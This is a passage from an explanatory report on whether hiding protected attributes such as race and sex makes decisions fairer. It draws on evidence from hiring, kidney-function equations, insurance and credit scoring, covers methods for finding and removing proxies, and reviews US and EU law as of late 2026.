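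Kaestner and Wang extended the period to 2019, when far more of the laws covered private employers. For young Black men without a four-year degree, they also found a fall of three to four points between 2004 and 2014, but then a rise of two points between 2014 and 2019. They found no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state-government jobs, and the estimated effect of those laws was so large that Kaestner and Wang doubt it is real. They suspect the laws did little because enforcement is difficult. In the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the law, so they had no need to guess who had a criminal record.

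The CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie, who found that these policies helped people with criminal records get public jobs, with no sign that employers fell back on racial stereotypes. Craigie acknowledged that the evidence is mixed once private employers are included.

None of this overturns the callback experiment, which measured something else. Some private employers probably do guess who has a criminal record when the box disappears, but it remains unproven that this reduces young Black men's employment across the country. Studies of other kinds of information also suggest that employers guess when they lack it. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, apparently because the tests let applicants disprove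 a stereotype. According to Econofact, a site where economists summarise research, employers became less likely to hire Black applicants after losing access to credit histories.

### Anonymous applications

Ban-the-box rules hide an applicant's criminal record but leave race visible. France tried hiding the applicant's identity. A 2006 law required employers to consider applications without names or addresses, but nobody enforced it. In 2009 the government set up a voluntary trial through the public employment service. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* summarises the results, which the economists Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon published in 2015.

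The employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed. For each vacancy, an agent picked applicants with suitable skills, and the researchers decided at random whether the firm would see ordinary or anonymous CVs. The anonymous CVs left out name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants.

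With anonymous CVs, the interview rate for minority candidates was 13 percentage points below that for others, compared with 2.4 points with ordinary CVs. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms interviewed and hired about as many people as before, so the gaps widened because they chose different people.

The likely explanation is which firms volunteered. With names visible, participating firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that had declined. They also gave less weight to a gap in a minority candidate's work history, perhaps because they knew that such candidates have a harder time finding work. An anonymous CV still showed the gap but hid the reason to excuse it. The trial didn't directly test anonymity at the 38% of firms that declined, so it doesn't show that anonymity would harm minority candidates at a firm that discriminates against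 them. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015.

France is the exception. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in Europe, Canada and Australia, reports that in most of them employers called back minority candidates about as often as comparable majority candidates when applications were anonymous. In Gothenburg, Sweden, where some districts of the local administration used anonymous applications between 2004 and 2006, both women and migrants got more interviews, but only women got more job offers. An interview reveals what the application hid, so discrimination may happen at that stage instead. Two Dutch trials found no difference in job offers between minority and majority candidates, whether or not applications were anonymous.

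According to the review, anonymity helps a group that employers had discriminated against and removes the advantage of a group they had favoured. In a small European trial with economists applying for research posts, blind screening lowered callbacks for women because the institution had been trying to recruit more of them. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (2025), an updated version that adds Finland, reaches the same mixed conclusion.

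Anonymity is also hard to achieve. A recruiter or a language model that screens CVs can tell a candidate's sex from a period of maternity leave, and may guess where her family came from if she is fluent in a particular language.

Blindness can also change who applies, which most of these trials would miss because they measured how employers treat the applications they receive. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) ran a large online experiment with participants acting as recruiters or candidates for a coding task. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the task applied more often when the CV hid their gender and age. The market was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real jobs.

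### Deletions that did change the result

Removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function had a large practical effect. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood using the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. A higher result means healthier kidneys. The standard American equation of 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A result of 18 would qualify, but the equation raised it to 20.9 for a Black patient, which was too high to qualify.

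Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), tested two ways of removing race from the kidney function equation against direct measurements. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units. Dropping only the race multiplier led to an underestimate of 7.1. Refitting the whole equation without race reduced that underestimate to 3.6, but the new equation overestimated everyone else's function by 3.9, while the old one had been off by only 0.5. Refitting therefore reduced accuracy mainly for patients who weren't Black. A task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended the refitted equation in 2021.

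Because the new equation did not undo past delays, the national transplant network required hospitals, from January 2023, to find Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed and correct their waiting times. Hospitals could do this only because they knew which candidates were Black. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received corrections averaging two years, and that over 2,800 of them had since had a transplant.

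The effects were more ambiguous in the European Union, where a court ruling has barred insurers since December 2012 from using sex to price individual policies. Who gains depends on the product. Women live longer on average, so a lifelong pension costs more to provide for a woman, and sex-blind pricing shifts money from men to women. Young men have costlier car accidents, so in motor insurance it shifts money from young women to young men.

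Insurers could still ask about other things, such as occupation. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"* (2015), Stephen McDonald found evidence that, among young drivers in Britain, motor insurance prices for people in mostly male occupations had risen relative to prices for people in mostly female ones. That would partly restore the old difference, but unevenly, because a young woman working as a plasterer would pay more on account of her male colleagues' driving.

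In criminal justice, leaving out sex can make a score less accurate for women. *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested a tool that American federal probation officers use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The tool does not consider sex. Among 14,310 offenders, both men and women with higher scores were arrested more often, but at any given score women were arrested less often than the tool predicted.

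Suppose that 80 men and 20 women have the same score, and that half of the men and 30% of the women reoffend. The tool learns a risk of 46% for all of them, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the women because there are fewer of them. If courts or probation officers act on the score, some women will face tougher treatment than their risk justifies, purely because the tool doesn't distinguish them from men.

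### Why blindness worked in some cases and failed in others

One might expect blindness to work whenever the decision-maker cannot recover what is hidden. This fits the best-known success, in which orchestras audition players behind a screen and hear only the music, which is what they need to judge. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reports that the practice had a strong effect on the number of women hired, although statisticians have since questioned how solid the evidence is. The failure of Facebook's tool also fits, since Facebook had a great deal of other data about each user and deletion changed little.

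The reoffending scores are an exception. The remaining data were a poor guide to a person's sex, so deleting sex from the data hid it, and women were worse off as a result. Knowing whether the information stays hidden lets us predict how much a restriction will change, but not whom the change will help.

The effect of hiding information depended mostly on how the decision-maker had been using it. The kidney equation used race in a way that kept Black patients off the waiting list, and removing race let them on sooner. The French volunteers had used names to make allowances for minority candidates, which they could no longer do when applications were anonymous. Removing the criminal-record box from application forms deprived Black applicants with clean records of the best evidence in their favour. Before hiding an attribute, an organisation therefore needs to find out whom its use currently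 helps and whom it hurts.

Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital tool lies outside this pattern, because its main fault was in what it predicted.

As with the lender's model, checking any of this requires records of the attribute. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data on race, and Sapiezynski and colleagues had to get theirs from voter files.

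## Can proxies be found and removed?

Developers can find many proxies and remove the part of a variable's influence that comes only from its link with race or sex. To do so, they nearly always need data on the protected attribute. They also have to decide what counts as a proxy, which researchers disagree about.

### What is a proxy?

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares definitions based on association, causation and intention. The simplest definition counts any variable correlated with the protected attribute as a proxy. That includes almost everything a lender might know about a person, and whether a variable counts depends on the population. A variable could be unrelated to race across Georgia but closely related to it in Atlanta. The definition also covers cases that few people would call discrimination. For example, a hospital might use a test for a gene variant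 to predict who will develop sickle cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test result is correlated with race, but the hospital uses it because the variant causes the disease.

Causal definitions are stricter. One requires the protected attribute to influence the proxy, but Tschantz objects that an effective proxy may not meet this condition. An employer that wants to avoid staff with high medical bills could prefer applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Neither this willingness nor low medical bills causes the other, but both come from good health, so the preference still gets the employer staff with lower bills.

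Other definitions depend on why someone chose the variable. Most people agree that it is wrong to choose a variable to harm a protected group. But training can give weight to a proxy without anyone intending it, as it did with the lender's district, and a definition based on intent would miss these cases.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct, and warns that banning even weak proxies would rule out almost all classification. It is still useful to ask whether a variable predicts the outcome for reasons other than group membership, as the sickle cell test does, or only because it reveals which group a person belongs to.

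The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) contains a test for this. A variable X is purely a proxy for the attribute A if it is associated with A but tells us nothing more about the outcome Y once we know A:

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | A).

In the lender example, district is a pure proxy by this standard because northerners and southerners of the same group repaid at the same rate, but the sickle cell test is not, because it predicts the disease even within a single race.

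The Board's staff applied the test to the credit records of 301,536 people. They built a scoring model from 19 credit characteristics, then estimated its weights again in two "race-neutral" ways, once using only non-Hispanic white people and once using everyone but with a separate term for race. A characteristic that had merely stood in for race should have lost its weight. None of the 19 lost much, and people's scores hardly changed.

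The gap between groups was still large. On a commercial credit score that the staff converted to a scale of 1 to 100, white people averaged 54.0 and Black people 25.6, and the Board's own model gave nearly identical results. A variable passes the test if it predicts repayment among white people too, even if past discrimination explains why Black people do worse on it, so the test does not answer objections to the gap itself.

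For age, the staff did find a partial proxy, the length of a person's credit history. It gained weight in the age-neutral models, so young people's scores fell and older people's rose. Under omitted-variable bias, this suggests that among people with equally long histories and otherwise similar files, the older ones were slightly worse risks. Deleting the variable also removes the proxy, but it has the opposite effect on the young. When the staff dropped the average age of accounts from the model for people with clean records, the scores of those under 30 rose by 5.4 points. The Federal Reserve Board found that age-neutral weights reduced accuracy less than deletion did, because length of history also predicts repayment independently of age.

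### Searching for proxies

The most direct way to search for proxies is to train a second model to guess the protected attribute from the other inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues did. This measures what a decision model could infer about a person, but the decision model might not use that information.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes how to search inside a decision model for a part of its calculation that is closely associated with the protected attribute and also affects the result. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) extends the idea to linear regression.

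A quicker check for a linear model is to train it with and without the attribute and compare the weights. In the lender's model, the weight on district would fall from 0.16 to zero once the attribute was included. Tschantz shows how this check can mislead. Suppose two variables are identical and both match the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either variable a weight of 1 on its own but about 0.5 when both are included, so whichever one the auditor suspects will look like a proxy for the other.

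Companies also need to know how strong a link is too strong. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Sharma argues that averages such as correlation hide variables that reveal a lot about a few people. In a standard set of American census records, 92.5% of the people born in Jamaica were Black, compared with 9.6% of everyone. Only 106 people in the data were born there, so the correlation between being born in Jamaica and being Black was 0.13.

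Sharma's test uses the most revealing value, or range of values, of each variable. It flags the variable if

max P(A = 1 | X in that range) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the factor by which the evidence must multiply the odds that a person belongs to the group. With B set at 19, the cutoff for Black people in the census data is 67%, so birth in Jamaica counts as a proxy. A fixed cutoff of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups. It would require evidence that multiplies the odds by 19 for a group that is half the population, and by about 614 for one that is 3%.

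Instead of deleting a flagged variable, Sharma adjusts it. A second model, g, calculates a correction from the person's other data, and the decision model receives

adjusted X = X + g(other inputs).

g is trained to make the most revealing range less revealing while keeping the corrections small. In Californian income data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", which made up 12% of the sample. Deleting education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that deletion lost.

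That result depends on the choice of B. Sharma set it at 3 for this example, but at 19 the cutoff would have been about 72%, and education would have passed unchanged. A more serious problem is that the decision model also receives the other inputs. A flexible enough model could calculate g from them, subtract it, and recover the original variable exactly. The adjusted column reveals less about race by itself, but the inputs together reveal as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that the test examines one variable at a time and misses combinations. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the method.

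Variables can act as a proxy in combination, which is a serious problem for any search for proxies. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes a study by the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who trained a model to predict race from the variables in American mortgage data. Together, the variables predicted race better than ZIP code did. Gillis concluded that regulators should examine a model's outcomes instead of trying to eliminate proxies one by one.

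*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives a small example from a German credit dataset. All the single applicants who wanted a car loan were men, so those two facts together revealed an applicant's sex, though neither did alone. The explanation for one applicant's good rating included both facts, so it could apply only to men even though it didn't mention sex.

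### Causal tests

Causal methods start with a diagram of what influences what. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the modeller label some of the variables that race influences as proxies. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would make no difference:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

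The "do" means that someone sets the value from outside, as in an experiment, which is different from observing people who already have it.

Suppose an employer treats neighbourhood as a proxy for race and also looks at commuting time. Let P be a number describing the neighbourhood, and let commuting time be X = αP + N, where N covers everything else, such as whether the applicant has a car. A linear prediction is then

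R = aP + bX = (a + bα)P + bN.

Deleting neighbourhood sets its weight, a, to zero, but neighbourhood still affects the prediction through commuting time, with weight bα. To cancel this effect, the employer has to set a = −bα, which leaves R = bN. The model must therefore keep neighbourhood as an input to subtract its influence. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deletion is enough only if the proxy influences none of the remaining inputs, which is rarely the case in rich data.

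Kusner and colleagues' standard, *counterfactual fairness*, applies to individuals. A person's prediction must be the same as it would have been if she had been of another race, with everything that her race influences changed accordingly:

P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a).

One way to meet the standard is to use only information that race does not influence. In the law-school data, Kusner and colleagues predicted grades from the "knowledge" that their causal model inferred for each student. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the model that only left out race and sex.

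According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), tests like the one by Kilbertus and colleagues depend on a correct causal diagram. If a lender and a regulator draw different arrows between race, schooling and income, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the data may not show which is right.

### Averaging the attribute out

A developer can also train a model with the protected attribute and then average the attribute out. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this type for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. The developer first trains an aware model, f(X, A). To score a person, the developer ignores her actual group, calculates what the model would predict for her as a member of each group, and averages the answers:

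score(x) = Σ p*(a) × f(x, a), summed over the groups a.

The weights p*(a) are the same for everyone, and are usually each group's share of the population. A blind model also averages over the groups, but its weights are P(a | x), the chance that a person with record x belongs to group a. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this as implicitly inferring the protected characteristic.

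For example, suppose a lender has two groups of equal size, and an applicant's chance of repaying is

0.50 + 0.20 × (has a steady job) + 0.20 × (belongs to group 1).

In group 1, 80% of people have steady jobs, compared with 20% in group 2. The last column of the table shows how far scores typically are from the true chance of repayment (the root-mean-square error).

| Model | Score with steady job | Score without | Gap between group averages | Typical error |
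|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.90 or 0.70 | 0.70 or 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Blind | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Averaged | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Blind, job also deleted | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 |

The blind model gives a steady job a weight of 0.32. Of this, 0.20 is the job's own effect, and the other 0.12 arises because the job variable partly stands in for group membership. Averaging removes the 0.12 and keeps the 0.20. The resulting scores are slightly less accurate than the blind model's, but much more accurate than if the lender had deleted the job variable as well. In the earlier lending example, where district had no effect of its own, averaging would give everyone the same score.

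Insurance researchers reached the same formula. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) credits Lindholm and colleagues with introducing it in 2022 as the "discrimination-free price". If the attribute adds nothing to the prediction beyond the insurer's other data, this price equals the blind price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) treats such a case as free of discrimination, even if those data are correlated with the attribute.

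Averaging can also help with label bias. In the earlier example, a bank wrongly recorded a quarter of group 2's repaid loans as defaults. An aware model would learn 0.80 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2, and averaging would give everyone 0.70. That is still too low, but by the same amount for everyone, whereas the blind model's errors fell mostly on the south of the city. Averaging works here because the bank's mistakes depended only on the group. Averaging out race would not correct for bias in arrest records that depends on where the police patrol.

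The method has other weak points. If a steady job matters more in one group than in the other, its averaged effect depends on the weights p*(a), which somebody has to choose. The model may also have to make predictions for kinds of people missing from its data. To average out sex for Yahya, a lender would need to know how single women with car loans repay, but the German data contain no such women. Not everyone agrees that averaging gives the right price, either. In an example in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), averaging always gives a price between the accurate prices for men and women, but the paper's own formula charges the riskiest policyholders more than the accurate price for men, who cost more to insure.

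### Erasing a concept inside a model

An image or language model converts each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. Information about race may be spread across many of these numbers, which is how Banerjee and colleagues could read race from the frozen features of a model trained only to detect disease. A developer may therefore have no column for race to average out. *Concept erasure* instead tries to remove such information by editing the representation.

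The best-known method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It relies on a fact about linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. If two groups have the same average representation, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. It first rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's, removes everything along that direction, and undoes the rescaling. In symbols,

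new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the direction to remove.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that on one of these numbers half of the women score −1 and half score 1, while all of the men score 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the number unchanged, but squaring it separates women from men perfectly. The later layers of a neural network can do this kind of calculation. A quadratic version of LEACE also equalises how much the groups vary, which would deal with this example, but a network might use a more complicated pattern.

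### The cost of removing everything

A developer could go further and require that scores be independent of the protected attribute. This must reduce accuracy if the outcome really differs between groups. In the example with steady jobs, the true repayment rate is 86% in group 1 and 54% in group 2. A score with the same average in both groups must be too low for group 1, too high for group 2, or both, and its typical error cannot be less than 0.16.

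Because exact independence can have such serious drawbacks, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study ways to achieve it partially. They find that the mathematical penalty for unfairness affects whose predictions change and by how much. One common penalty moves everybody's prediction part of the way towards equality. Another makes predictions fully equal for some people and leaves the rest unchanged.

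### Building a blind model with sight

Almost all of these methods need the protected attribute at some stage. Sharma's method needs it to measure proxies and train the adjuster, averaging starts with a model that uses it, and LEACE needs representations labeled by group. American credit files do not contain race, so the Federal Reserve Board had to match them with Social Security records. Private lenders cannot do that, and the law generally forbids them to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages.

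Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Sharma shows how this can hide a proxy. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and the estimate gives every member a 90% chance of belonging to it and every non-member a 10% chance. If 95% of the people in some range of a variable's values are members, the estimated share will be only 86%, and the variable will pass a test with a cutoff of 95%. The method fails altogether if the suspected proxy is ZIP code, because the estimate itself uses the address.

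*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) suggests using complaints about biased decisions to find proxies. If two inputs are correlated only because race influences both, the correlation should disappear among people of a single race. So if everyone who complains belongs to the same group, an auditor who doesn't know which group it is can still look for inputs that are correlated in the full data but not among the complaints. But real complaints will rarely come from only one group.

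Correcting a model with an estimated attribute is also risky, because scores that are fair between the estimated groups may be unfair between the real ones. Take the averaged scores from the job example, and suppose that the lender wants both groups to have the same average but has to guess each person's group from their district, which matches it 90% of the time and is unrelated to jobs within each group. Northerners average 0.748 and southerners 0.652, so the lender subtracts 0.048 from every northerner's score and adds 0.048 to every southerner's. Both districts now average 0.70, but group 1 still averages 0.722 and group 2 averages 0.678. More than a third of the original gap remains, and the lender won't detect it if it checks only the estimated groups.

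Generali Lince and colleagues report that correcting predictions using an estimated attribute generally fails to achieve fairness. In their comparison, this correction left the gap between the real groups in place, while a method they designed for cases where the attribute is missing brought the two groups' predictions into line. The finished model never receives anyone's race but still has to estimate it, because the method adjusts each prediction using the probability that the person belongs to one group or the other. Earlier work by two of the researchers had shown that the most accurate fair prediction depends on that probability when the attribute is missing.

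## Which inputs are forbidden, and who decides?

Some laws forbid decision-makers to use an attribute, and others forbid them even to hold data about it. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of data altogether, while a Colorado law places few limits on insurers' inputs but requires testing of their results.

| Rule | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders' use of race, sex, age and other attributes | In force, but the federal regulation dropped disparate impact in July 2026 |
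| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Employers' use of race, sex and other attributes, and neutral rules with unequal effects | In force, but federal agencies have had orders since April 2025 to abandon disparate impact |
| Colorado Senate Bill 21-169 | Unfairly unequal results from insurers' data and models | Law since 2021 |
| EU equal-treatment directive, after *Test-Achats* | Insurers' use of sex in individual prices and benefits | No exemptions since December 2012 |
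| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 9 | Processing of data on ethnicity, health, religion and similar matters | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Certain uses, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025, with two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Nothing: it permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias | In force since July 2026 |

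### The American retreat from testing results

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or against people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer-credit law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has also forbidden them from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by these attributes. Separate cutoffs did far better than blindness in Lipton and colleagues' admissions data, but an American employer could not lawfully use them on a hiring test.

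For decades, regulators read both laws as covering disparate impact too. The idea comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

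Regulation B, the credit regulation, included an "effects test" from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Under this test, a lender could keep a practice with unequal effects only if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means.

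That last condition is powerful against statistical models because there is often another model that is about as accurate but produces less unequal outcomes (model multiplicity). Someone challenging the lender in the earlier example could point out that it approved 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, then look for such a model.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, though with less help from the government, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

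Credit law was easier to change because the effects test was in the regulation, not in the statute's text. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, proposed removing the test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. On 22 April 2026, it adopted the rule as proposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

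The legal dispute is about what Congress meant. The CFPB argues that the credit statute's wording does not authorise the test. Title VII also mentions practices that adversely affect a worker's status, and the credit statute has no comparable phrase, which supports the CFPB's position. NCLC replies that both statutes forbid discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the test for credit, and that Congress has amended the statute several times since without removing the test.

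Fair-lending groups sued the CFPB in Washington in May over its final rule on Regulation B (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second lawsuit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The CFPB's interpretation may not survive, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision freed judges from having to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

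If it does, legal compliance will depend much more on blindness. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion counts as discrimination only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of" advantaging or disadvantaging a protected group. A training program set the weight on the lender's district variable, and nobody intended it. Once the lender has deleted group membership, it has done nearly everything the federal credit regulation requires, although its approval rates still differ by 80 percentage points.

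The new rule also restricts uses of race and sex that help disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders could previously set up special credit programmes for these groups, defined by race or sex if necessary. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

Some loan applicants are still protected against disparate impact, which occurs when a practice has unequal effects on different groups. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact. Several states have their own rules for other loans, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with unequal effects may still break state law.

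### Colorado's test of results

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 restricts how insurers use outside consumer data, such as credit histories or purchasing habits, and models built on them, without listing forbidden variables. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for people with that attribute, and those outcomes exceed what a reasonable link to insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs, would justify.

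In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, they would then test individual variables.

This approach can catch the lender's district variable, which deletion misses. The regulator still has to make the hard decision of how far insurance costs can justify a gap.

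### European limits on using and holding data

A European directive of 2004 forbade insurers from using sex to set prices and benefits, but let member states exempt insurance where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged Belgium's exemption for life insurance. In March 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive's exemption would be invalid from 21 December 2012 because, with no end date, it contradicted the aim of equal treatment.

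The court did not dispute that women live longer. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had argued that differences in life expectancy depend heavily on how people live, and that insurers may not use sex as a proxy for habits that are harder to measure.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, also from 2011, allow insurers to use data that correlate with sex if the data are real risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This rule resembles the Federal Reserve Board's test for a pure proxy, and it explains how insurers could lawfully keep using occupation. Their use of occupation seems to have restored some of the old price differences. Insurers may also keep records of customers' sex for purposes such as calculating reserves. The ruling therefore restricts how insurers set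 an individual's price but still lets them check their results.

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to collect, store or otherwise process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership. The ban also covers data on health, genes and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can record an applicant's sex under the ordinary data-protection rules but needs an exception to record her ethnicity.

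Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that the word "revealing" extends the article to proxies. Under the European Court of Justice's case law, data is covered if it can indirectly reveal something sensitive. A postcode becomes sensitive data when an organisation combines it with other data to estimate someone's ethnicity, and the estimate is sensitive even if wrong. Some legal scholars want to limit the article to inferences that are reliable or intentional, because otherwise almost any data could fall under it. Their worry seems reasonable, because many ordinary variables predicted race or sex in the studies of proxies.

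Legislators may loosen Article 9 of the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had just agreed on a position for negotiating the wider GDPR changes.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring concerns where data come from and what they are used for. Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city could use records of fare-dodging to collect fines, but not to decide who gets public housing. The Act also bans systems that infer a person's race or religion from biometric data, such as facial images.

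*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) introduced the newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans concern outputs, but the regulation lists data cleaning among the safeguards a developer might use.

### A permission to look for bias

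The same regulation changed the AI Act's exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. The original exception, Article 10(5), let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Legislators replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that make or use other AI systems and models.

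The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applied, so organisations can rely on it now. The duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, do not start until December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Organisations that are not providers of high-risk systems have the permission but no duty to use it.

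EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the conditions from the official text. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse, record why it needed them, and keep other parties from accessing them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. These conditions protect the people the data describe, but a bank that wants to repeat its audit a year later may have to collect the sensitive data again.

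### Auditing without the attribute

Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that lenders must still ensure fairness, though they cannot directly check whether they have done so. Outsiders will also have less data for checking this, because in May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices, reasons for refusal and detailed racial categories from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

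The usual workaround, estimating race from surname and address, relies on a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the share of each group that lives in a given area:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. This calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

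The lending example shows how an audit based on such estimates can go wrong. The auditor knows only each customer's district, which matches their group 90% of the time. She can assign everyone to the likelier group, or count each northerner as nine tenths of a member of group 1 and one tenth of a member of group 2, and southerners the other way round. With the cutoff at 0.70, she would find these gaps in approval rates, in percentage points:

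| Lender's model | True gap | Gap if she assigns people to groups | Gap if she counts fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware (uses group) | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Unaware (uses district) | 80 | 100 | 80 |

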